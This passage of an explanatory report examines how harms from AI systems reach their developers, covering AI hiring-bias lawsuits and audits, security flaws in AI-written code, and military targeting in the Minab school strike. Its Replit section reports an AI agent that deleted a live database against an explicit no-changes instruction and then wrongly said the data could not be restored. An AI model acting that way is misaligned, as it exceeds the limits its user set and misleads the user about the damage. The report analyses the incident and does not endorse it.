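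A hundred rejections are also weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,600 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. That is nearly 400 people in a million, even without discrimination. The real number would probably be higher, because some people keep applying for jobs that don't suit them.

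Mobley sued Workday, which handled all of his applications but wasn't the employer in any of them. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. In July 2024, however, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort people by age, where the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable because the employer chooses the criterion.

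Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The disparate impact claim remained, which alleges that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Mobley needs statistics to support this claim but does not have to prove intent.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to join individually. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred,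 was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

More than 15,000 people had joined the age collective by November 2026. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Lin let most of the other claims go ahead in June, including one that Workday's software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent all affected applicants as a class. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, about ten years after Mobley's first applications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

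### How many applications it takes to see a gap

Suppose that software advances 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) in a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a statistician needs this many applicants in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of applicants needed.

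With 3,200 people in each group, the software would advance about 320 younger applicants and 256 older ones. The difference of 64 is 2.8 times the typical chance variation of about 23. With 100 in each group, it would advance about ten and eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

An applicant has only her own results, and even an employer may have too few to detect a racial gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 employers that used the same vendor, and each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race. At the vendor's average racial mix, about 340 of the 2,404 would identify themselves as white and 86 as Black. If the rates for those two groups were 10% and 8%, the chance of detecting the gap would be less than one in ten. An average employer that combined all 11 of its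 positions would have about an even chance, but a combined figure can hide differences between jobs.

The vendor handles applications for all these employers, so it comes closest to having enough data. But Workday's contracts forbid it to look at the confidential personal data it stores about applicants unless a court orders it to. It can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's permission, an applicant's score. It may not know applicants' ages, but Lin suggested estimating them from facts such as graduation year.

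That apparently hasn't happened. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's November filings, in which the company says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they had obtained contained no ages. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people.

Some of the delay seems to be the plaintiffs' own fault. In its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that their lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but hadn't subpoenaed any of them by mid-January. The lawyers said they were still waiting for Workday's "bias audit documents, data and analysis".

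Workday argues that the people who joined the suit describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If the software were causing the harm, one might expect a difference. But nearly everyone who joins such a suit has a history of rejections, whatever software the employers used. The court papers can't test the argument well. A more useful test would compare all applicants to the same employers before and after they switched the feature on, to see whether older people's chances fell relative to younger people's. Workday and its customers could probably assemble the records for this, but an applicant could not.

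### What the lawsuits could force into the open

If Mobley's case continues, it could make Workday's internal tests public. The company says it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, and that its technology looks only at qualifications. The tests could show whether those claims are true, and whether Workday measured the effect on older applicants before anyone sued. A settlement could keep the tests private, as settlements did with the evidence in the Character.AI cases.

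Job applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026 argue that its assessments of job seekers are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that lets Americans check their credit records. If a court agrees, applicants would have a right to see the reports and dispute mistakes in them. An applicant could then learn, for example, that software had scored her poorly because it misread a date on her CV.

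Her report wouldn't show whether the software disadvantages older people, because it would contain only her own score. Mobley's case might show that it does, without explaining why a particular applicant was rejected. If thousands of people obtained and compared their Eightfold reports, they could start to analyze the scores statistically without the vendor's help, although people who request their reports wouldn't be a random sample.

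### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues got the kind of data that Mobley's lawyers lack. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or block the research. (Mobley's complaint also mentions pymetrics, as a tool that employers could use through Workday. Workday says it merely provides a connection to other companies' tools.)

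The software worked like this:

1. The applicant played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought.
2. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database.
3. The model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

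An employer with thousands of applications was unlikely to look further at anyone without a recommendation. The researchers checked the results with the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a rough test. They divided each group's success rate by the most successful group's rate and recorded "adverse impact" if the result was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Applicants who gave their race as | Recommended, all positions together | Ratio to the white rate | Share of positions with adverse impact on the group |
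|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The totals look acceptable, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar totals that showed no cause for concern. The last column comes from testing each position separately. Racial differences within positions can cancel out in the totals. If the software recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one position, and the reverse for an equally popular position, the total is 50% for both groups.

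When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will appear to show adverse impact by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, so the lower figure is safer to use. It may still miss some cases, because the study left out positions where fewer than 30 people had given their race.

Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it paid had confirmed that the training of seven models included a constraint against adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model that treats groups alike on its training data may not do so with later applicants. Pymetrics had the results for all these positions on its own servers, but its published analysis combined them and so did not expose the problem.

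The study also found that rejections tended to fall on the same people. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would have been about 3% if each application had independently faced a 41.8% chance of rejection, the average for all applications. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers. Some employers also shared the same model. To the applicant, these rejections would look like separate employers reaching the same conclusion.

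Some screening tools score applicants on games, but newer ones often use language models to read CVs. Researchers commonly test language models by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the scores. The results conflict. Some models favoured white-sounding names and others favoured women or Black applicants, depending partly on how the task was worded. These tests isolate the effect of the name very well, but the applicants are invented, and a slightly lower score doesn't harm an applicant if the employer interviews everyone above a much lower threshold.

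Even real records don't show which applicants were harmed. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black candidates would have earned a recommendation if, for the positions with adverse impact, the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group. Many more applications than that failed, and the calculation can't identify which of them would have succeeded. Some of the additional candidates recommended would also have been rejected at the interview. The study therefore gives a regulator good grounds to investigate, but an individual applicant can't use it to prove her own case.

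### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City tried to make this kind of harm visible without waiting for a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

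The audits have to report how each sex and racial group fares, along with the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. They don't cover age or disability, so they would not help with two of Mobley's main claims. An employer can also publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* checked 267 employers and found 14 audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. (A later paper puts both numbers at 13.) *Null Compliance* could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. It also suggested that companies were withholding unfavourable audits, since a published ratio below 0.8 could invite a discrimination suit and ignoring the law might be less risky.

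New York City keeps no public collection of the bias audits it requires for hiring software. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record of the tool's results from the year before.

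Missing data on race makes the published ratios less reassuring. Suppose an audit reports that software selected 100 of 200 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9. Another 600 applicants didn't state their race. If 100 of these were Black and the software selected 20 of them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 110 out of 300, or 37%. If the white rate stayed at 50%, the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that gaps in the data could often hide a failure of this kind.

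Another problem is that the city's guidance lets auditors use data a vendor has collected from several employers. An audit of pymetrics done this way could have reported the reassuring totals in the table and missed the positions where Black applicants did badly.

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends mostly on complaints to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), so applicants have to notice that an employer used a covered tool without an audit. Timko and Schmidt describe the New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Most of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached the right department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP had examined 32 companies and identified very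 little non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints and better reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported. Those refusals matter more than the misdirected calls, because a better complaint line won't help people who don't know they have anything to report.

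The department has since become more active. It got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in early 2026, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement. The department also enforces many other consumer and labour laws, so more enforcement may not mean more hiring audits.

### From the vendor to the model's developer

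Workday and pymetrics both sell screening tools, and pymetrics trained its own models, so it was also the developer. A report of harm takes a longer path when a vendor builds its tool on a general language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. News of a biased result then has to pass from the applicant to the employer, then to the vendor, and then to the developer.

The Mobley case and the New York audits provide no evidence that reports of harm reach the developer of the underlying model. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the audit results on their websites, but it doesn't require anyone to send the results to that developer. Gerchick and colleagues' database of audits lists the employer, the auditor and the vendor of the tool. An outsider who wanted to know whether several badly performing tools relied on the same general model would have to ask the vendors.

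A vendor has some reason not to tell the developer that its model seems to score older applicants lower, because doing so would create a document that lawyers could demand in a case like Mobley's. Like the software firm in the pharmacy example, the vendor may also just correct its own product, which would leave other vendors using the same model with the same fault.

The developer could check its usage logs, if its contract with the vendor allows it to keep and read them. The logs would contain CVs and scores, but usually not applicants' race or whom the employer interviewed. Testing the model with invented CVs before any applicant complains is probably the developer's best chance of finding the fault. But the results may change with the vendor's instructions, which the developer didn't write, and with the employer's threshold, which it may never see.

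## Security flaws in code written by AI

People whose data is at risk from a security flaw usually have nothing to notice, unlike a rejected job applicant, who at least knows that she didn't get the job. The program works normally until somebody attacks it. By the time someone finds the flaw, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the programmers may not remember that a model wrote the code.

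### Where the model's part drops out of the record

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Its owner can keep a list of the people allowed to give it orders. For the chat service Feishu, the code that checked this list accepted a sender's display name as well as their fixed ID. Users can change their display names, so an attacker could give the agent orders by changing his name to match an ID on the list. The check would have seemed to work in everyday use.

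This flaw is listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The entry's description names the affected versions and explains the attack, but doesn't mention AI. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of flaws that AI tools introduced, links the flaw to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Information about a model's role can disappear at several points. Once a programmer accepts an AI suggestion, it looks like any other code in the file. She saves her changes as a "commit" in Git, the system most projects use to record their history, with an author, a date and a short message. Some AI tools add a line listing the tool as co-author, which she can delete, and others add nothing. After a reviewer approves the work, the project may combine, or "squash", several commits into one. Mesa, a company that makes software for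 tracking AI-written code, warns that the new commit can lose its link to records attached to the old ones. Its own tool stores the model's name with each commit and copies it to the new commit when commits are squashed.

Once a program is released, its users see only a name and a version number. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the program's maintainers, who fix it. None of them needs to know which model wrote the faulty line, so they have little reason to ask.

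### Tracing published flaws to AI tools

The Vibe Security Radar tries to recover the connection by working backwards:

1. It collects public security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It compares the code before and after the fix, then uses "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
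4. A language model studies the fix to work out what was wrong, and judges whether the AI-assisted commit caused the flaw or merely changed the same file.

By March 24, 2026, the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 flaws to AI tools. It rated 43 of them high or critical. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

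Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives less than 0.2%, which understates AI's share of published flaws. The radar could trace only the 24% of advisories that came with a fix, or about 11,200. Even among those, a commit without a signature may still contain AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count was a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and seemed to rely heavily on AI. Its developers had removed most of the signatures, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

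Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number of flaws across open-source software was probably five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700. This estimate is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw, and it leaves out closed-source programs and flaws that never get a public identifier.

Claude Code appears in the radar's list more than any other tool. Zhao says this is mainly because it always leaves a signature, whereas GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which complete a line as somebody types, leave no trace. This gives AI companies an incentive not to label their tools' code, because the company that labels most reliably gets most of the blame. The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes, but AI companies get no comparable benefit for making their mistakes easier to find.

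According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao wants a "feedback loop" that would show which tools and ways of working are riskiest. The radar's public table still doesn't list the model's version, which is important to developers. Some tools, such as Cursor, also let users choose among several companies' models, so the tool's name doesn't always identify even the model's developer.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched public GitHub projects for comments in which programmers named the AI tool they had used, treated the code from that line onwards as AI-written, and scanned it for flaws. This method can find AI-written code when the commit has no AI signature, but only if the programmer credited the tool, and some of the code below the comment may be the programmer's own.

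*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier that recognises AI-written code from the code itself to examine commits in the top 1,000 GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It found nearly identical insecure passages in projects with no maintainers in common, which suggests that the passages came from the same models. Flaws introduced by AI also lasted longer when people reviewed the code superficially. However, a classifier can mistake a person's code for a model's, and people who learn from AI-written examples may come to write in a similar style.

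### How often models write insecure code

Testing models directly avoids the problem of tracing. The security company Veracode has given the same kind of test to successive models since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task asks a model, without mentioning security, to complete a function that it could write either securely or insecurely. Veracode's scanner then checks the answers.

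| Kind of flaw | What can go wrong | Secure answers, 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can break the encryption | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Text that a user types becomes a command to the database | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text that one user types runs as code in another user's browser | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
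| Log injection | Text that a user types creates false entries in the program's records | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

The 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the later ones from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. A programmer can prevent most cross-site scripting by using a safe standard function, but preventing log injection requires tracing a piece of text through the whole program, which may be why models have improved so little at it.

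Veracode announced in October 2026 that the average share of secure answers had risen to 62%, from 56% in July. Vonk couldn't reconcile this with the results for the four kinds of flaw, which average 50.4%, and pointed out that Veracode had tested 18 models instead of 11. Some of the rise may therefore come from a stronger selection of models. The claimed record is doubtful too. Veracode (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had beaten the previous high of 68% by scoring 73%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. On an 80-task test, the difference between 72% and 73% is less than one task. (Veracode also sells scanners that find such flaws, so alarming results are good for its business.)

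Veracode's test doesn't include people, so it can't show whether a model that gives insecure answers 38% of the time is worse than a person. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programmers working with AI agents, includes that comparison. The researchers ran a scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Commits made by "vibe coding", in which people leave the writing to an agent, added 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, about four times the 0.12 added by commits that people wrote alone. Commits that people and agents wrote together added 0.15.

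Nobody assigned the work at random, so vibe coders may have been less experienced or building riskier things, such as new web apps. Scanners can also flag code that an attacker couldn't exploit. But the low figure for joint work is encouraging, because it suggests an agent adds much less risk when a person stays involved.

### What a delay does to feedback

Suppose a flaw takes 12 months to surface and the developer replaces its model every four months. Model A comes out in January and immediately writes code containing the flaw. Model B replaces it in May, and Model C follows in September. Somebody discovers the flaw the following January, just as Model D comes out, so the report concerns a model three generations old. Because Model D has already finished training, the earliest model that can benefit from the report is Model E, in May.

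If the models produce 100 of these flaws a month, they will have produced 1,600 by the time E arrives. Even if E never makes the mistake, reports will keep coming in at 100 a month for another year, because those flaws are already in people's programs. A developer that judged its progress by the number of reports would see no improvement during that year and might conclude that its correction had failed.

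Four months is a reasonable assumption for how long a model is in use before it is replaced. Veracode was testing GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 in spring 2026, and GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 by October. The time a flaw takes to surface varies much more. One OpenClaw flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, which appear to be dates, and was on the radar's list by March 24, about a month later. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws that had gone undetected for decades in some of the world's most thoroughly tested software.

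Early counts of AI-written flaws will consist mostly of those that surface quickly. Suppose that models write flaws at a steady rate for 11 months, about as long as the radar's coverage, and that each flaw has the same chance of being found every month and takes a year to be found on average. Only about 35% of the flaws would be found by the end of the 11 months. The radar's count could therefore keep rising for some time even if models stopped writing insecure code.

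AI may also shorten the time it takes to find flaws. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. If flaws surfaced after two months and a new model still came out every four, half of the reports would arrive while the model responsible was still the newest. But many of the flaws reported in June were probably old, so the increase doesn't show how long a flaw written today will stay hidden.

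### When an old report is still useful

A report about a model three generations old is still useful if its successors have the same weakness. By Veracode's figures, the share of answers that were secure against log injection was 12% in 2025 and 12.6% in October 2026, so a report of this weakness in a 2025 model would have described most of the newer ones quite well. A report is much less useful if the developer has since corrected the weakness, or if the cause was something other than the model, such as a coding tool that didn't give the model the relevant file.

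The developer can often find out which of these is true. Git keeps the project as it was just before the faulty commit, so an engineer can give that code to the current model, ask for the same feature and see whether the flaw comes back. She would have to reconstruct the original request, because Git doesn't normally keep it. She would also have to repeat the test several times, since the model's answers vary. But the effort is small compared with the harm from a security breach.

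Old flaws can also affect new models directly. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested whether agents copy the mistakes they find in a project. In 96 tasks that added a new application beside existing ones, insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of tasks from real projects in C and C++, languages prone to memory errors, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. Telling the agents to be careful about security helped but didn't stop the copying.

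When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project, and in 69.9% they recognised the flaw they had introduced. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't very reliable, but the experiment supports this one, because the agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A flaw that Model A wrote can therefore lead Model D to write another, and fixing the old code removes the first flaw and makes the second less likely.

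Log injection also shows that late reports aren't the only problem. Developers could have read about the weakness in Veracode's results in 2025, but more than a year later the average had barely changed. Veracode's scores don't show whether developers tried to correct the weakness and failed, or cared more about whether the code ran.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

A harm that appears immediately is much easier to report. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he found that he could. Lemkin described all this on X, with screenshots.

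He noticed the damage quickly and knew which product had caused it. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company was separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app couldn't destroy the app's real data. This is a sensible fix because it works even when the model misbehaves.

However, the correction protects only Replit's customers, not people who use the same model through another company's tool. Replit's agent relied at least partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Neither company seems to have said publicly that Replit sent Anthropic the logs or that Anthropic changed a model because of them. Anthropic's staff very likely saw the story, but they wouldn't have learned from news articles what the agent's full instructions were or what it had read just before it deleted the data. So even though the victim did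 everything right, there is no public evidence that the model's developer learned anything specific.

### Blaming AI for the outages of November 2026

People can also see AI where there is no evidence of it. In mid-November 2026 a series of failures hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The FAA's failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The title of a magazine article, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), presupposed that AI was involved, and its summary reported panic buying. In December a headline still raised the question, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026), although according to the article's summary the outages weren't attacks.

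The organisations mostly gave more ordinary explanations, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Microsoft traced its failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer, and said that AI and agents weren't the cause. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

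AI had an indirect role in at least one outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Clayton said some systems, including at the NSA, didn't restart properly afterwards. If he is right, the model correctly found a flaw and the trouble came from installing the fix. Reporting the outage to the model's developer as a fault in the model would be misleading, though the developer might still learn to give organisations more time before a flaw becomes public.

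Microsoft's denial leaves some questions open. The company has an interest in defending AI, which it sells, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues noted that it didn't immediately explain what the summer's network fix was for. Its statement also doesn't fully rule out that a model wrote the defective code months earlier, though there is no evidence that one did. If Microsoft kept a reliable record of which lines its AI tools wrote, it could confirm this or rule it out.

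## The air strike on a school in Minab

The developer of a language model used in war may have nothing it can search to find the cause of a harm. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts run as high as 175. The US military was choosing targets with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he doesn't know what part Claude played.

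### What officials have confirmed

By late November the Pentagon had published no findings. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, noted that as of June the US had not officially admitted harming civilians. The US had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

Almost everything else about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. Their accounts and a few public statements give this outline of the inquiry:

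- The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026).
- On March 5, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, recall.
- On March 7, President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it, according to ProPublica.
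- By March 12 the US had begun a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- On July 13, Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week.
- In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly ready for months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff that the report would stay closed until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

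The missiles probably went where the planners aimed them. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and on 12 other structures in the adjoining Revolutionary Guard compound. Someone familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that there was early confusion about why the school was on the target list. Both details suggest that the school was hit because it had been put on the list by mistake.

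### How a school stayed on the target list

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in a partisan newsletter. Despite the title, the summary lists AI as only one of several causes. A shorter summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV agrees on the main points.

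The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to set the strike's coordinates, according to a preliminary finding that The New York Times reported and Futurism relayed.

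The military has several chances to catch such a mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure for a fixed target, based on interviews with former military leaders:

1. Analysts add the site to a list that the US has built up over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it.
2. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check that the target is still legitimate.
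3. If something looks odd, they can ask for a closer check by software that compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one in Minab.

Maven speeds up this work, which was valuable in a war where US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One (2026) points out that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but fewer people were available to question the choices. Erfan writes that Hegseth had cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

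To establish where the error arose, an investigator would need a record from each stage:

| Stage | What reportedly happened | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence data | The main database still listed the site as military | The history of the site's entry, and of the 2019 note that never reached it |
| Targeting software | Maven did not flag the outdated information | Which sources Maven could search, and what it displayed about the site |
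| Language model | Unknown | Whether anyone used a model on this target, and if so the version, the documents they gave it and its answer |
| Human decision | Someone approved the target | Who approved it, how long they spent on it and what they had in front of them |

Each record is of little use without the others. Suppose an officer asked Claude to summarise the files on the compound and then approved the strike. The record of the approval alone wouldn't show what went wrong. If the files didn't include the 2019 note, the data was at fault. If they included it but the summary left it out, the model contributed to the error. If the summary mentioned a school and the officer missed the line, the model worked correctly.

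### Claude's reported role

Press reports disagree about what Claude does inside Maven. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the system uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, quickly scanning and summarising documents. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

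These reports all concern the campaign as a whole, which reached about 13,000 targets by early April. None shows that anyone used Claude on the file for Minab. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the naval compound was a fixed site that had been on a list for years.

Claude may not be the only language model that could have contributed to the error. The Trump administration said in a federal lawsuit that the military had used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). If a language model did contribute, an outsider couldn't yet know which company to notify.

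### Who can see the records

Anthropic apparently can't check for itself what part, if any, its models played in the strike. In a June interview reported by The Next Web, Amodei said that the company lacked access and didn't know "exactly how these models were used". Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so no data reaches the developer automatically, as it can when the developer hosts the model. Even someone with a security clearance would need an official reason to see the files on Minab.

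The Pentagon presumably holds most of the records in the table. Palantir may be able to see some of them, since it built Maven under a $1.3 billion contract and has to maintain it. A report of a fault in Claude would therefore have to go from the military to Anthropic, perhaps through Palantir, and someone would have to clear it for release.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were also in a dispute. Amodei had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge permanently blocked the label in August, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026). During the case, either side could have used a finding about Claude against the other, which would have made it harder for them to discuss errors frankly.

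Amodei also said that Anthropic's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web objects that he can't know this if he doesn't know how the military used the model. He could reasonably infer from Pentagon policy that a person approved the target, but not how long that person had to decide or whether they saw anything that might have changed their mind.

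Palantir was in a better position to learn from the strike. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This shows that a software supplier can make a relevant change within about seven months despite secrecy. It isn't an admission of fault, because a company can improve a product that worked as designed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that civilian protection had become part of the company's sales message by November.

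There is no comparable public evidence about Anthropic. The company could still run a useful test without seeing classified documents. The press reports contain enough detail for its engineers to write fictional files about a compound, one with an old military label and another with a newer note about a playground, and count how often Claude's summary mentions that the files conflict. They would need to test the version that the military has, since Lawfare describes a separate defence model called Claude Gov. The test could reveal a weakness before another strike, though it wouldn't explain what happened in Minab.

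### Old data, ignored warnings or too much trust in software

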